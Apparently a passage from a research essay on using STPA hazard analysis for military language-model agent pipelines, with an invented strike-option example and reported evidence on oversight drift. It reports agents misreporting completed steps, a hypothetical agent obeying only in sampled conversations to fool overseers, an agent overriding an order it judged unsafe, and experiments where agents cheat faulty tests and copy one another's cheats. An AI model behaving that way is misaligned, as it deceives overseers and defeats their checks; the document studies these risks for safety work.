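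Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA already deals with people, who are controllers nobody can fully inspect. This defence is reasonable, although Leveson's list of flaws is least developed for human controllers. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may differ from people in speed and in how widely deception could spread. An agent's account of its own work is also unreliable feedback. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds at a task after completing only the first and last of its five steps, but reports completing all five.

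An earlier study, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), reached a similar conclusion about the method as a whole. It applied STPA to a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The study found that STPA's main concepts and steps carried over, but that analysts had to adapt them for systems that were opaque, autonomous or complex in their output. It provided a guideline, called PHASE, based on this experience. None of the three cases involved a language-model agent, so the study supports using STPA on AI in general more than on agents.

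### Enforcing the constraints from outside

Even if an analyst must assume that a model may take any action available to it, engineers can limit which actions are available. Doshi and colleagues propose a way to derive such limits from an STPA. The analyst lists the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then inverts those values to get losses. The analyst then works out which behaviour could lead to each loss and writes requirements to prevent that behaviour.

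The calendar agent has two requirements. Its emails must not include private information without the user's permission, and it must promptly tell everyone invited when an event changes. The researchers turn these into rules that a program could check. One concerns where information may go, and the other concerns the order of tool calls, because an email to each guest must directly follow every change. Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and handle it in one of four ways:

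- **Block** it, if it would send private details to someone not invited.
- **Require** it, if a change to an event has to be followed by an email.
- **Allow** it without asking, if it is the first email to a guest about a change.
- **Ask the user**, if it is unclear whether private information should be included.

Asking people to confirm only unclear cases is meant to keep them from approving requests out of habit, a known problem when they receive too many. The software also needs labels that identify private data and describe what each tool can do.

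The researchers checked the idea with a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of the system that a program can search exhaustively up to a set length. The search quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify the guests under the rules. The result holds only for the modelled tools and assumes that the labels are correct. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. Their procedure borrows from STPA but omits the control diagram and the four types of unsafe control action, so it is only a limited test of the method.

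*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same kind of outside control and states its limits. The method covers actions that happen out of order or too often, such as deploying software before a person has approved it or using one approval twice. It can stop an agent from leaking a password if the leak requires a forbidden action, but not if the agent includes the password in a message it is allowed to send.

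This is a serious limit for staff work. A program can make sure that the register check comes before the briefing and that an officer approves each option once, but it cannot easily tell whether a permitted summary has left out an important doubt. Engineers could require a separate field for doubts so that a program could at least detect when it was empty, but an agent could still fill it with something trivial.

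### Agents built on the same model

A commander who has a second agent check the first one's work benefits less if both run on the same model, because whatever misled the first agent may also mislead the second. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. They also describe conformity bias, in which agents that are supposed to judge independently reinforce one another's errors.

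Suppose the first agent misreads 1 report in 100 and the checker misses 1 error in 100. If their errors are independent, a mistake gets past both in 1 report in 10,000. Now suppose that half of the first agent's errors have a cause that always misleads the checker too. The rate becomes:

0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

That is about 1 report in 200, so the second agent has only halved the number of mistakes. The figures are invented. Reid and colleagues offer guidance on looking for shared errors but do not estimate how common they are.

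STPA has an advantage over older methods here because it doesn't multiply failure probabilities, so it never assumes that the agents are independent. But a standard control diagram would show the agents as two separate boxes, without showing that they share a model. The analyst can fix this with a small adaptation, adding whoever selects and updates the model as a controller above both agents. For every scenario in which the first agent goes wrong, the analyst should then ask whether the same cause would defeat the second agent's check. Buying the second agent from another company may help, but different companies' models may have learned from much of the same text.

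### Agents with unintended goals

The difficulties so far concern agents that do their assigned work badly or in unexpected ways. An agent might also pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not try to solve this problem, but they include unintended goals among the causes an analyst should consider.

In their chat-monitoring example, developers have trained the agent to value privacy highly, so it leaves some threats unflagged because a flag would identify the people involved. In a more troubling scenario, the agent can predict which conversations the overseers will sample and follows its instructions only in those. The samples look good, so the overseers leave the agent in service. This feedback is false because the agent is responding to how people check it.

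Departing from instructions can be safer than following them. In another scenario, the overseers order the agent to flag every use of a certain term. The agent doesn't comply, because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. If the overseers notice and force it to obey, a real threat is more likely to go unseen. An analyst who treated every departure from an order as a fault would miss this danger.

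STPA addresses part of the problem. An unsafe control action is unsafe whatever the agent's goal, and external limits on tool calls can stop a deceptive agent as well as a mistaken one. The analyst can also mark each place where people rely on the agent's own account of its work and add another source of feedback there. But STPA does not show whether a particular agent has unintended goals, and evidence about those has to come from studying the model. The search for scenarios also has no clear end if the agent can find a way around each new safeguard.

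Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the framework could apply to AI far more capable than people. They suggest that an analysis might still be useful if it convinced designers that a planned system was uncontrollable and that they should not build it.

### Evidence that agent teams fail through interaction

The case for analysing a whole pipeline would be stronger if researchers had measured how often agents that work well alone fail together. So far the evidence is mostly indirect. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* reviews studies of failed agent systems, including MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent runs. The recurring failures are poor coordination, dropped steps and stopping too early. The paper concludes that the critical failures come from how designers connect the steps. It also presents a tool for checking those connections before a system is used,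 so this conclusion favours its own tool.

*AgentS4D* (2026) reports more precise figures from tests of agents that carry out tasks in a user's workspace. Of 4,461 unsafe runs, 97.74% showed signs of unsafe behaviour at two or more stages of the work. In 818 of the unsafe runs, about 18%, the delivered result showed no sign of unsafe behaviour, and the agent still completed the task in 810 of those. A supervisor who read only the delivered result would have had no reason to object. This supports checking the intermediate steps, but the stages belong to a single run, so the figures do not measure errors passing from one agent to another.

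A direct test would have to separate failures caused by interaction from the ordinary errors of individual agents. Researchers could first give each agent correct inputs and measure how often it did its step correctly. If five agents each managed 98% and their errors were independent, the pipeline should be right about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.904). A much lower rate would suggest that interactions between the agents were causing errors. For instance, one agent might write a summary that a person would understand but the next agent misread. Reid and colleagues include such misinterpretation among their six failure modes, along with errors that spread from agent to agent.

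### Leveson's warning about nuclear command

Leveson, who invented STPA, wrote in a 2019 essay on inadvertent nuclear war that nuclear command systems should exclude "unassurable technologies like AI" and use as little software as possible. She attributed the absence of accidental nuclear detonations to simple mechanical protections and very conservative engineering, and worried that the armed forces would find newer, untrustworthy techniques too tempting. She did not expect AI to become trustworthy in the foreseeable future, even with new methods of analysis.

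Leveson was writing about nuclear weapons, several years before armed forces began using language-model agents. Staff work on conventional operations usually leaves more room to correct a mistake. Her reasoning still applies to language models, because she objected to systems that engineers cannot fully specify in advance or test exhaustively.

Bellay and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that organisations have long built safe systems around people who make mistakes, and think engineers could do the same with agents. Their approach is most convincing where something independent, such as a mechanical lock or a program that intercepts tool calls, can block the unsafe action, and less so where the danger comes from a judgement that only another reader could check. Doshi and colleagues, who also want to make agents safe to use, accept that some high-stakes settings may call for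 very limited autonomy or no agents at all.

### Military analyses so far

People working for the US military have considered STPA for language models since at least January 2024. That month, Schulker (2024) proposed it in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* for a program that would answer questions about military planning orders. In May, a Pentagon-sponsored webinar, DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), named STPA as a technique for evaluating AI systems.

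In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, an analysis for the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) examined a language model that retrieves documents before answering, together with the analyst who uses it, in a fictional intelligence task. They reduced the dangers to six scenarios because long lists overwhelmed the people who had to set priorities for testing. Only one scenario, undetected poor output, received a high rating for both technical risk and effect on the mission. The analysis covers one model and one user, so it does not address how an error might pass between agents.

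Outside the military, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) works through all four steps of STPA but follows only one of 18 hazards and four unsafe control actions to the end. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI developer's internal coding agents.

The closest military example of an agent as a controller is a wargaming exercise by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a single operator who tells an AI agent what a swarm of drones should do to guard a base. The agent sends the drones mission commands and receives their positions and status. One team planned the defence using a version of STPA that covers deliberate attacks, while another used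 a modified version to plan attacks.

The defenders had not anticipated 52% of the attackers' 21 ideas. They had also omitted the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable, which the attackers included. In one successful attack, the intruders create ambiguous signals that draw a drone away from its route. The drone misses the real threat even though it is working correctly, because it is designed to investigate such signals. Since both teams used a form of STPA, the gap reflects differences between analysts as well as the limits of the method. One exercise cannot show how well another team would have done.

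No published STPA appears to cover a military pipeline in which several language-model agents pass staff work to one another. The armed forces may have done such analyses without releasing them. The nearest public examples involve one model with one user, or an agent whose drones an operator can track. Neither includes the step in which one agent rewrites another's findings.

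## A worked STPA of an agent pipeline that prepares strike options

All details of the example below are invented, and it does not describe Agent Network or any other real programme. A headquarters keeps a record of each possible target, with its position and a status of "not checked", "cleared" or "protected". Five agents and an officer work on these records.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| **Watch agent** | Summarise each incoming report, with its time and source |
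| **Location agent** | Tie each described place to a building, and correct the position when a better report arrives |
| **Protected-site agent** | When given a position, look it up in a register of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, and set the mark |
| **Options agent** | Draft a strike option from the record's current contents and submit it to the officer |
| **Orchestrator** | For each new record, assign the tasks of locating, checking and drafting, in that order |
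| **Officer** | Approve only options marked "cleared" |

At 10:00 the protected-site agent looks up a warehouse, finds no entry in the register and marks the record "cleared". At 10:20 a fuller report arrives, and the location agent corrects the position by 60 metres, to the building next door. The register lists that building as a clinic. At 10:30 the officer receives an option with the new position, still marked "cleared".

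Every part has met its specification. The warehouse was clear, the correction was right, and the options agent copied the record accurately. If the officer approves the option, the headquarters will have ordered a strike on a clinic listed in its own register.

### What the reliability arithmetic leaves out

Suppose each of the five agents does its step correctly 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five steps are right is:

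0.99^5 ≈ 0.951, or 95.1%

The clinic case belongs to the 95.1% because all five steps were right, so a manager who reads the other 4.9% as the risk might miss it. Improving each agent to 99.9% would raise the total to 99.5% without reducing this hazard. It could even make the hazard more common, since a location agent that catches more of its early mistakes also makes more corrections, and each correction can leave an old clearance in place.

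Probability becomes useful once someone has identified the sequence. If 1 in 200 cleared records moves to a different building before the officer decides, 1 option in 200 has a clearance for the wrong building. The headquarters could measure that rate from its logs, but only if someone knew to look for it.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analyst lists two losses: deaths or injuries among civilians, and deaths or injuries among friendly forces. Each has a hazard:

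- **Protected building:** the headquarters has an approved strike on a protected building.
- **Delay:** the headquarters has no usable option against an imminent attack.

Without the delay hazard, a pipeline that never approved anything would look perfectly safe, and the analyst could recommend any amount of checking. Here, "protected" describes what the building actually is, whether or not the register lists it.

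Inverting the first hazard gives the constraint that the headquarters must not approve a strike on a protected building. A further constraint is that if the headquarters does approve such a strike, someone must detect the violation and stop the strike in time.

The control structure has four controllers and six control actions.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
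| **Orchestrator** | Assign task, cancel task | Notices that a task is finished |
| **Protected-site agent** | Grant clearance, revoke clearance | The position in its assigned task, and the register |
| **Options agent** | Submit option | The record's position and mark |
| **Officer** | Approve option | The submitted option |

Leveson and Thomas recommend checking that the diagram contains every control action the controllers' responsibilities require. This diagram gives nobody a way to withdraw an approval, so nothing enforces the constraint on stopping a mistaken strike.

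The watch and location agents have no control actions in this diagram, because their output is information for others to use. An analyst could reasonably count the location agent's correction as a control action, since it redirects the strike. Leveson and Thomas say that mislabelling a command as feedback usually makes little difference to the results, because analysts find in the fourth step what they left out of the third.

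The protected-site agent also lacks the feedback its responsibility requires. It has to keep the mark accurate for the building in the record, so it needs to know which building that is, but it receives a position only when the orchestrator assigns a check. After 10:20 its process model still contains the warehouse, and nothing in the design would update that model.

An attentive analyst could therefore find the central flaw before listing any unsafe control actions. The remaining steps show how many ways that flaw can lead to harm and which repairs would be incomplete.

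### The 24 candidates

Pairing the six control actions with the four types of unsafe control action gives 24 candidates. The fourth type, "stopped too soon or kept up too long", does not apply to four of the actions. Cancelling and revoking take effect at once and have no duration. Assigning a task and granting a clearance each have an opposite command, so the worksheet records a clearance that lasts too long as a late or missing revocation.

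Submitting and approving are different because neither has an opposite. An option stays in front of the officer, and an approval stays in force, until someone acts on it. That leaves 20 candidates to examine. These are the important ones:

| Controller and control action | Context that makes it unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Orchestrator does not assign a register check** | The position has moved to another building since the last check | Protected building |
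| **Orchestrator cancels a register check** | The officer is considering an option that depends on it | Protected building |
| **Protected-site agent grants clearance** | The building is a school that the register does not list | Protected building |
| **Protected-site agent grants clearance too late** | The location agent has already replaced the position it checked | Protected building |
| **Protected-site agent does not revoke clearance** | The record has moved from the cleared building to a protected one | Protected building |
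| **Protected-site agent revokes clearance** | The position has moved a metre within the same building, during an attack | Delay |
| **Options agent submits an option** | The clearance belongs to a different building from the position shown | Protected building |
| **Officer approves an option** | The building is protected | Protected building |
| **Officer leaves an approval in force** | The position moves to a protected building after the approval | Protected building |

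Three of these happened between 10:20 and 10:30. The orchestrator did not assign a new check, the protected-site agent did not revoke the clearance, and the options agent submitted an option whose clearance belonged to another building. If any one of these controllers had acted differently, the false "cleared" would not have reached the officer. If the officer approves, four controllers will have contributed, and an investigator who checks each one against its specification will find nothing wrong.

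The table also includes dangers that did not occur that morning. For example, the officer might have approved a strike on the warehouse at 10:15. The location agent would then have moved the record to the clinic five minutes later, with the approval still in force. If the firing unit had read the target's position from the record, it would have struck the clinic. A more careful officer could not have prevented this, because the option was sound when the officer read it.

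### The 60 combinations of two actions

Six actions form 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, which gives 60 entries. The most important pair is assigning a new check and revoking the old clearance when the position has just moved to another building.

| | Clearance not revoked | Clearance revoked |
|---|---|---|
| **No new check assigned** | Unsafe: the old clearance stands | No false clearance, but the option stalls |
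| **New check assigned** | Unsafe until the result arrives | Safe |

The top left cell is a gap of the kind that STPA-Teaming looks for, because each controller can leave the job to the other.

The bottom left cell is easier to miss. Most engineers would probably fix this pipeline by having it recheck whenever a position changes. But if the check takes three minutes and the officer opens the option after two, they still see "cleared" beside the clinic. The pipeline therefore has to withdraw the old clearance before it starts the new check.

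Other pairs depend on the order of events, which the four combinations leave out. If the protected-site agent revokes a clearance before the options agent drafts the option, the draft shows the change, but a draft written earlier still shows "cleared".

Granting and revoking can conflict in a similar way. Suppose the protected-site agent is running a slow check on the warehouse and a quick one on the clinic. The quick check finds an entry for the clinic and revokes the clearance. The slow check then finds no entry for the warehouse and grants clearance. The record now shows the clinic as "cleared", even though both checks were correct.

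With only six actions, the analyst could instead examine every combination of all six, since there are 2^6 = 64 of these, hardly more than the 60 entries for pairs. Examining pairs saves effort in larger systems. Twelve actions form 66 pairs and 264 entries, compared with 4,096 full combinations. But an analyst who examines only pairs can miss a danger that requires three particular choices at once.

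### Three loss scenarios

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "feedback is late", in the fourth step. Such a list hides how causes combine and in effect turns the work back into a failure modes analysis. A scenario should explain why the controller acted as it did.

The location agent writes the corrected position into the record. Its specification requires nothing more, because its designers assumed that anyone who needed the position would read it there. The orchestrator has a notice that the register check is finished and treats that check as final. The protected-site agent has no open task. Neither is notified that the building has changed, so neither acts, and the officer's screen shows the new building's position with the old building's register check result.

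**The orchestrator treats 60 metres as a small change.** In this version the designers have noticed the gap, and the orchestrator receives every correction. Its prompt also includes an instruction to avoid repeating completed work. It classes a 60-metre correction as a refinement of the same location and assigns no check. That would be sensible in open desert, but in a town 60 metres can separate a warehouse from a clinic. The controller behaves unsafely even though its feedback is correct. Because the orchestrator is a language model, the analyst cannot rule out this behaviour by reading its rules.

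**The register is out of date.** The building next door became a school two years ago, but the register doesn't list it. The location agent reports its correction, the orchestrator assigns a new check, and the protected-site agent finds no entry. It grants a new clearance, which is current and covers the correct position. The officer then approves a strike on a school, even though every step that failed in the other two scenarios worked.

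### Constraints that would have stopped it

The analyst inverts the unsafe control actions and uses the scenarios to make the results specific:

- A clearance applies to one position and one time, and the officer must be able to see both.
- When a record moves to another building, the clearance ends at once, before any new check begins.
- The protected-site agent is the only controller that grants or ends clearances, and the location agent must notify it of every correction.
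- A clearance also carries the date when someone last confirmed what the building is used for.
- The officer can withdraw an approval until the weapon is released.

An ordinary program can enforce the rule about position without a language model's judgement. It can store the position that the protected-site agent checked, compare it with the position in the option, and block the officer's approval if the two belong to different buildings. This also handles the slow check on the warehouse, because a clearance for the warehouse no longer counts for the clinic.

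Giving clearances a single owner removes each controller's excuse for leaving the job to the other, and it lets an investigator know whom to question.

With these constraints in place, the mark would have changed to "not checked" at 10:20. The orchestrator would have assigned a check, and a few minutes later the protected-site agent would have marked the record "protected". At 10:30 the officer would have had no option to approve.

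### Running the third step again

The constraints change the system, so the analyst returns to the third step and examines the new design. "Revoke clearance" was rare and is now frequent, so its other entries matter more.

Suppose the headquarters follows 40 records, and the location agent refines each position six times an hour, usually by a metre or two. If every change ends the clearance, the protected-site agent must run 240 checks an hour. If each check also alerts the officer, an alert arrives every 15 seconds, and almost all of them concern the same building as before. The officer will soon dismiss alerts without reading them, including the one about the clinic. During an attack, the constant loss of clearances could also leave the officer with no option to approve, so the rule contributes to both hazards, including the one it was written to prevent.

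If the program ignores moves of less than 15 metres, it has to compare each new position with the one that the protected-site agent checked. If it compared each position with the previous one, six moves of 10 metres would move the recorded position 60 metres to the clinic without triggering a check. Ending the clearance when the position leaves the outline of the checked building would be better still, although that depends on an accurate map.

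Putting a time limit on clearances creates a different problem. If a clearance lasts 10 minutes and options wait 15 minutes for the officer, every option will expire before the officer reads it. The limit has to be longer than the wait, or the pipeline has to renew clearances while options are waiting.

The single owner can also become a bottleneck. If the protected-site agent stops working, no record can be cleared, and an officer under attack will want a way around it. Designers will probably add an override, which is a new control action that can itself be unsafe. The override and "withdraw approval" bring the number of control actions to eight, so the analyst now has 32 candidates and 28 × 4 = 112 paired entries.

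A revocation also doesn't remove the word "cleared" from any option already in front of the officer. Either the screen must read the mark from the record at the moment of approval, or the options agent must withdraw the draft.

In practice, an analyst can stop when another pass reveals no new danger that the designers need to act on, although this does not prove that the design is safe.

### What testing each agent alone would have shown

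Each agent would have passed if tested individually. Given the two reports, the watch agent summarises both accurately. The location agent switches its answer to the correct building when the better report arrives, which a tester would count in its favour. The protected-site agent correctly returns "cleared" for the warehouse and "protected" for the clinic. The options agent reproduces the record it receives, and the orchestrator assigns its three tasks in order.

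More tests of this kind would give the same result, because each one checks a single agent's output for a given input, while the hazard comes from a change that occurs after one agent has finished and before another begins.

Testing the whole pipeline would be better, but might still miss the problem. If 1 record in 200 moves to another building after clearance, a tester who makes 100 complete runs has about a 61% chance of never seeing it, since 0.995^100 ≈ 0.61. Even when it occurs, the finished option looks complete, so to notice the error the tester would have to compare the option's position with the one the protected-site agent checked.

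The tester can derive the test case from the unsafe control actions. The tester clears a building, moves the record to a protected building next door, and checks what the officer receives. One run of this test is enough to expose the flaw in this design.

The example contains a planted flaw, so it cannot show that an analyst would find such flaws in a real headquarters. A real pipeline would have many more records, agents and officers, and nobody would give the analyst a timeline of the accident.

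### The Minab school strike

Outdated information about a building appears to have contributed to a real strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while The Intercept (2026) reported at least 175 people killed, most of them children.

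No published official finding establishes the cause. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the results of the Pentagon's investigation. An unnamed official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported on 15 October that the Pentagon would withhold its report until after the midterm elections, and no release seems to have followed.

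Most of what is known about the data therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They agree that American forces carried out the strike and relied on old information. Officials told The Intercept that the military had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency and mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security attributes the core error to how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had coded the target. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school.

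It is less clear why nobody corrected the information in the following ten years. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported in March that investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached US Central Command, or whether the DIA had anything newer. Later reports offer several explanations, which could all be true:

- An analyst had raised concerns about the site as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating it as a target. Kaine (2026), a US senator, cited public reporting of this in a July letter asking the Secretary of Defense what procedure exists for such concerns.
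- A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes, but its findings never reached the targeting database, a source told CNN, according to The New Arab. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, similarly describes a missed analyst's note and systems that did not exchange information.
- Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence was badly out of date, CNN reported. Two of its sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

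AI's role, if any, is also unsettled. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Neither report establishes that software selected the school. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Just Security says the inquiry was considering human error, an AI-assisted system or both, although officials thought an AI cause unlikely.

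Some of these reports resemble parts of the invented example. Revalidating a target against old data is like checking a building against an outdated register, since each check repeats the old answer. A tool whose findings never reach the database is like a location agent whose correction reaches nobody. But there is no public evidence that language-model agents passed work to one another before the Minab strike, so it is not evidence of how such pipelines behave.

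The example also has nothing like the reported warnings, since its officer had no sign that anything was wrong. This difference affects the remedy. If the main problem was that the surveillance tool and the database were not connected, engineers could connect them. If commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, another warning might have made no difference. The missing constraint would then be a rule about who may override a warning, and on what evidence.

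## Drift in agent pipelines and the signs by which it can be seen

The constraints in the invented example would protect the clinic on the day engineers installed them. A year later, the register check might still run, but the distance threshold might be wider, the model newer, and the officer someone who has already approved thousands of options. Rasmussen attributed this kind of change to pressure to save money and effort. Agents do not get tired or bored, so something else would have to push their work toward the boundary of safe performance.

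### Pressures on a pipeline

Much of the pressure toward drift comes from the limited capacity of the people around the agents. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives an illustration in which human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 50 targets need 25 hours of review a day. The headquarters must then add officers, leave some targets unreviewed or review them faster, and faster review takes the fewest resources. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that the volume of AI research output may overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts.

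*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how people move from approving each action to watching a stream of actions, and then to reading a summary afterwards. Reviewers become complacent because the system is usually right. Managers also remove approval steps, which they see as bottlenecks when the surrounding software works in seconds.

Shereshevsky makes a related argument about the law of war, which permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armed forces have left many targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. A system that produces far more targets could push practice toward the legal limit without anyone breaking the law. This closely resembles Rasmussen's migration, with a legal boundary in place of a safety boundary. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical rather than empirical.

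### People who loosen prompts, thresholds and permissions

Suppose the protected-site agent is running too many checks, so a supervisor raises the distance threshold for a check from 15 metres to 25. The queue shortens and nothing bad happens. Rasmussen's concept applies strictly here, because a person under pressure has given up some of the safety margin for efficiency.

Practical drift means that practice departs from written procedure, so the term does not usually apply to changes in a prompt or threshold. The prompt or threshold is itself the written procedure, and the software follows the new version exactly, so practice and procedure change together. Strictly, the term applies only when people leave a rule in place and work around it, for example by granting a temporary permission that nobody withdraws.

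Carlucci and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such changes could add up. They applied three methods to a hypothetical but typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a document describing how a system is supposed to work for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with other public reports and laws. The sources described four control actions without naming anyone to carry them out, including maintaining the access policy and pausing or restricting an agent. They named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. The researchers stress that the companies may have assigned these jobs internally.

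In one unsafe control action found using STPA, the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the danger but had to follow a slow decision procedure, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue.

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for accidents that could arise from ordinary variation in work. They draw each activity as a function and record up to six aspects of it: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The output of one function can be the input or control of another. They then ask what would happen if several functions were at the acceptable end of their normal range at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues drew six functions and found four patterns of degradation.

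One pattern has been called correlated control drift. The same policy function sets the agent's prompt, the developers' coding standards, the review requirements and the monitoring thresholds. Over months, exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the number of changes grows while the number of reviewers does not. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures and weaken control.

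Suppose four independent controls each miss 1 error in 10, so that all four miss 1 in 10,000. If each control drifts to missing 3 in 10, the combined rate rises to 0.3^4 = 0.0081, or about 1 in 123. Each control still catches most errors, but 81 times as many get past all four. The increase would be larger if the controls also started to miss the same errors.

In codebase saturation, agents' work gradually becomes the standard for judging later work. An agent writes code and tests, people accept them, and the next agent reads them as examples. If the agents have a consistent bias, the tests that should catch it will eventually have the same bias. A headquarters could have this problem if its agents drafted new estimates from an archive of estimates that agents had written.

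In rationale-anchored review, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, then checks whether the code matches the explanation. This can make even a careful reviewer with plenty of time less independent. Because this weakness exists from the start, it is better described as a condition that makes drift harder to catch than as drift itself.

In the remaining pattern, model swap discontinuity, the company replaces the model overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one. This is closer to the asynchronous evolution that Leveson and her colleagues found in the Black Hawk case, and neither migration nor practical drift describes it. A supervisor watching for a gradual trend would see nothing before the change.

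Carlucci and colleagues say that FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed directly ("work-as-done"). They had only public documents, so they modelled "work-as-imagined" and could not confirm that any of the patterns occurs in practice. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns. FRAM normally assumes that technology varies little, and they had to drop that assumption for an AI agent. The method also does not cover an agent that deliberately works around its controls. The four patterns are therefore plausible hypotheses that someone with access to a real pipeline could test.

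### Officers whose review becomes routine

Migration, in its strict sense, applies to human reviewers, who have limited time and can save effort by checking less. If a written rule requires the check, practical drift also applies in its strict sense. For example, an officer who is required to open the source reports before approving an option might find for months that the summaries are accurate, and stop opening the reports.

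The best evidence of gradual change comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents for public projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code.

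The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it sensible. Yu, Jia and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They emphasized their finding that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because approving a change requires less explanation than rejecting it.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), found that a straight line fitted the rise in approvals better than sudden steps did. It also tested whether the wording of comments could give early warning. Measures such as vocabulary variety and technical detail stayed flat as reviewers gained experience. Where the wording did change, it mostly followed the change in approvals. A supervisor who read a sample of comments would probably not have noticed the rise.

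Military experiments are more reassuring, but they measure something different. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and then decided whether to change their answers. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets ignored correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public did.

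In an experiment Shereshevsky describes, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes what appears to be the abstract of the same study, which describes 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system.

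These results count against the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. They do not show what happens after six months of daily use, because the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and each cadet judged only ten aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate, so more accurate agents could make an officer's review less reliable.

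In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, and it was entirely false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that military aircraft were already in the air before anyone found the mistake. He sees the incident as an apparent textbook case of people trusting automation too much, but says nobody has reported exactly how the analyst used AI. Review failed at least once, but a single incident cannot show that review had been getting worse.

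### Agents that copy one another

Agents can also change their behaviour without anyone altering their instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

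Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would exaggerate this difference. But when Vaid controlled the record's contents, a single accepted cheat still raised the rate from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 9% to 86% in an older one.

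The starting figure of 44% is high because the agents in that experiment had also read that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading this, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without reading it. The prospect of acceptance seems to have had an effect like the one Rasmussen attributed to cost and workload.

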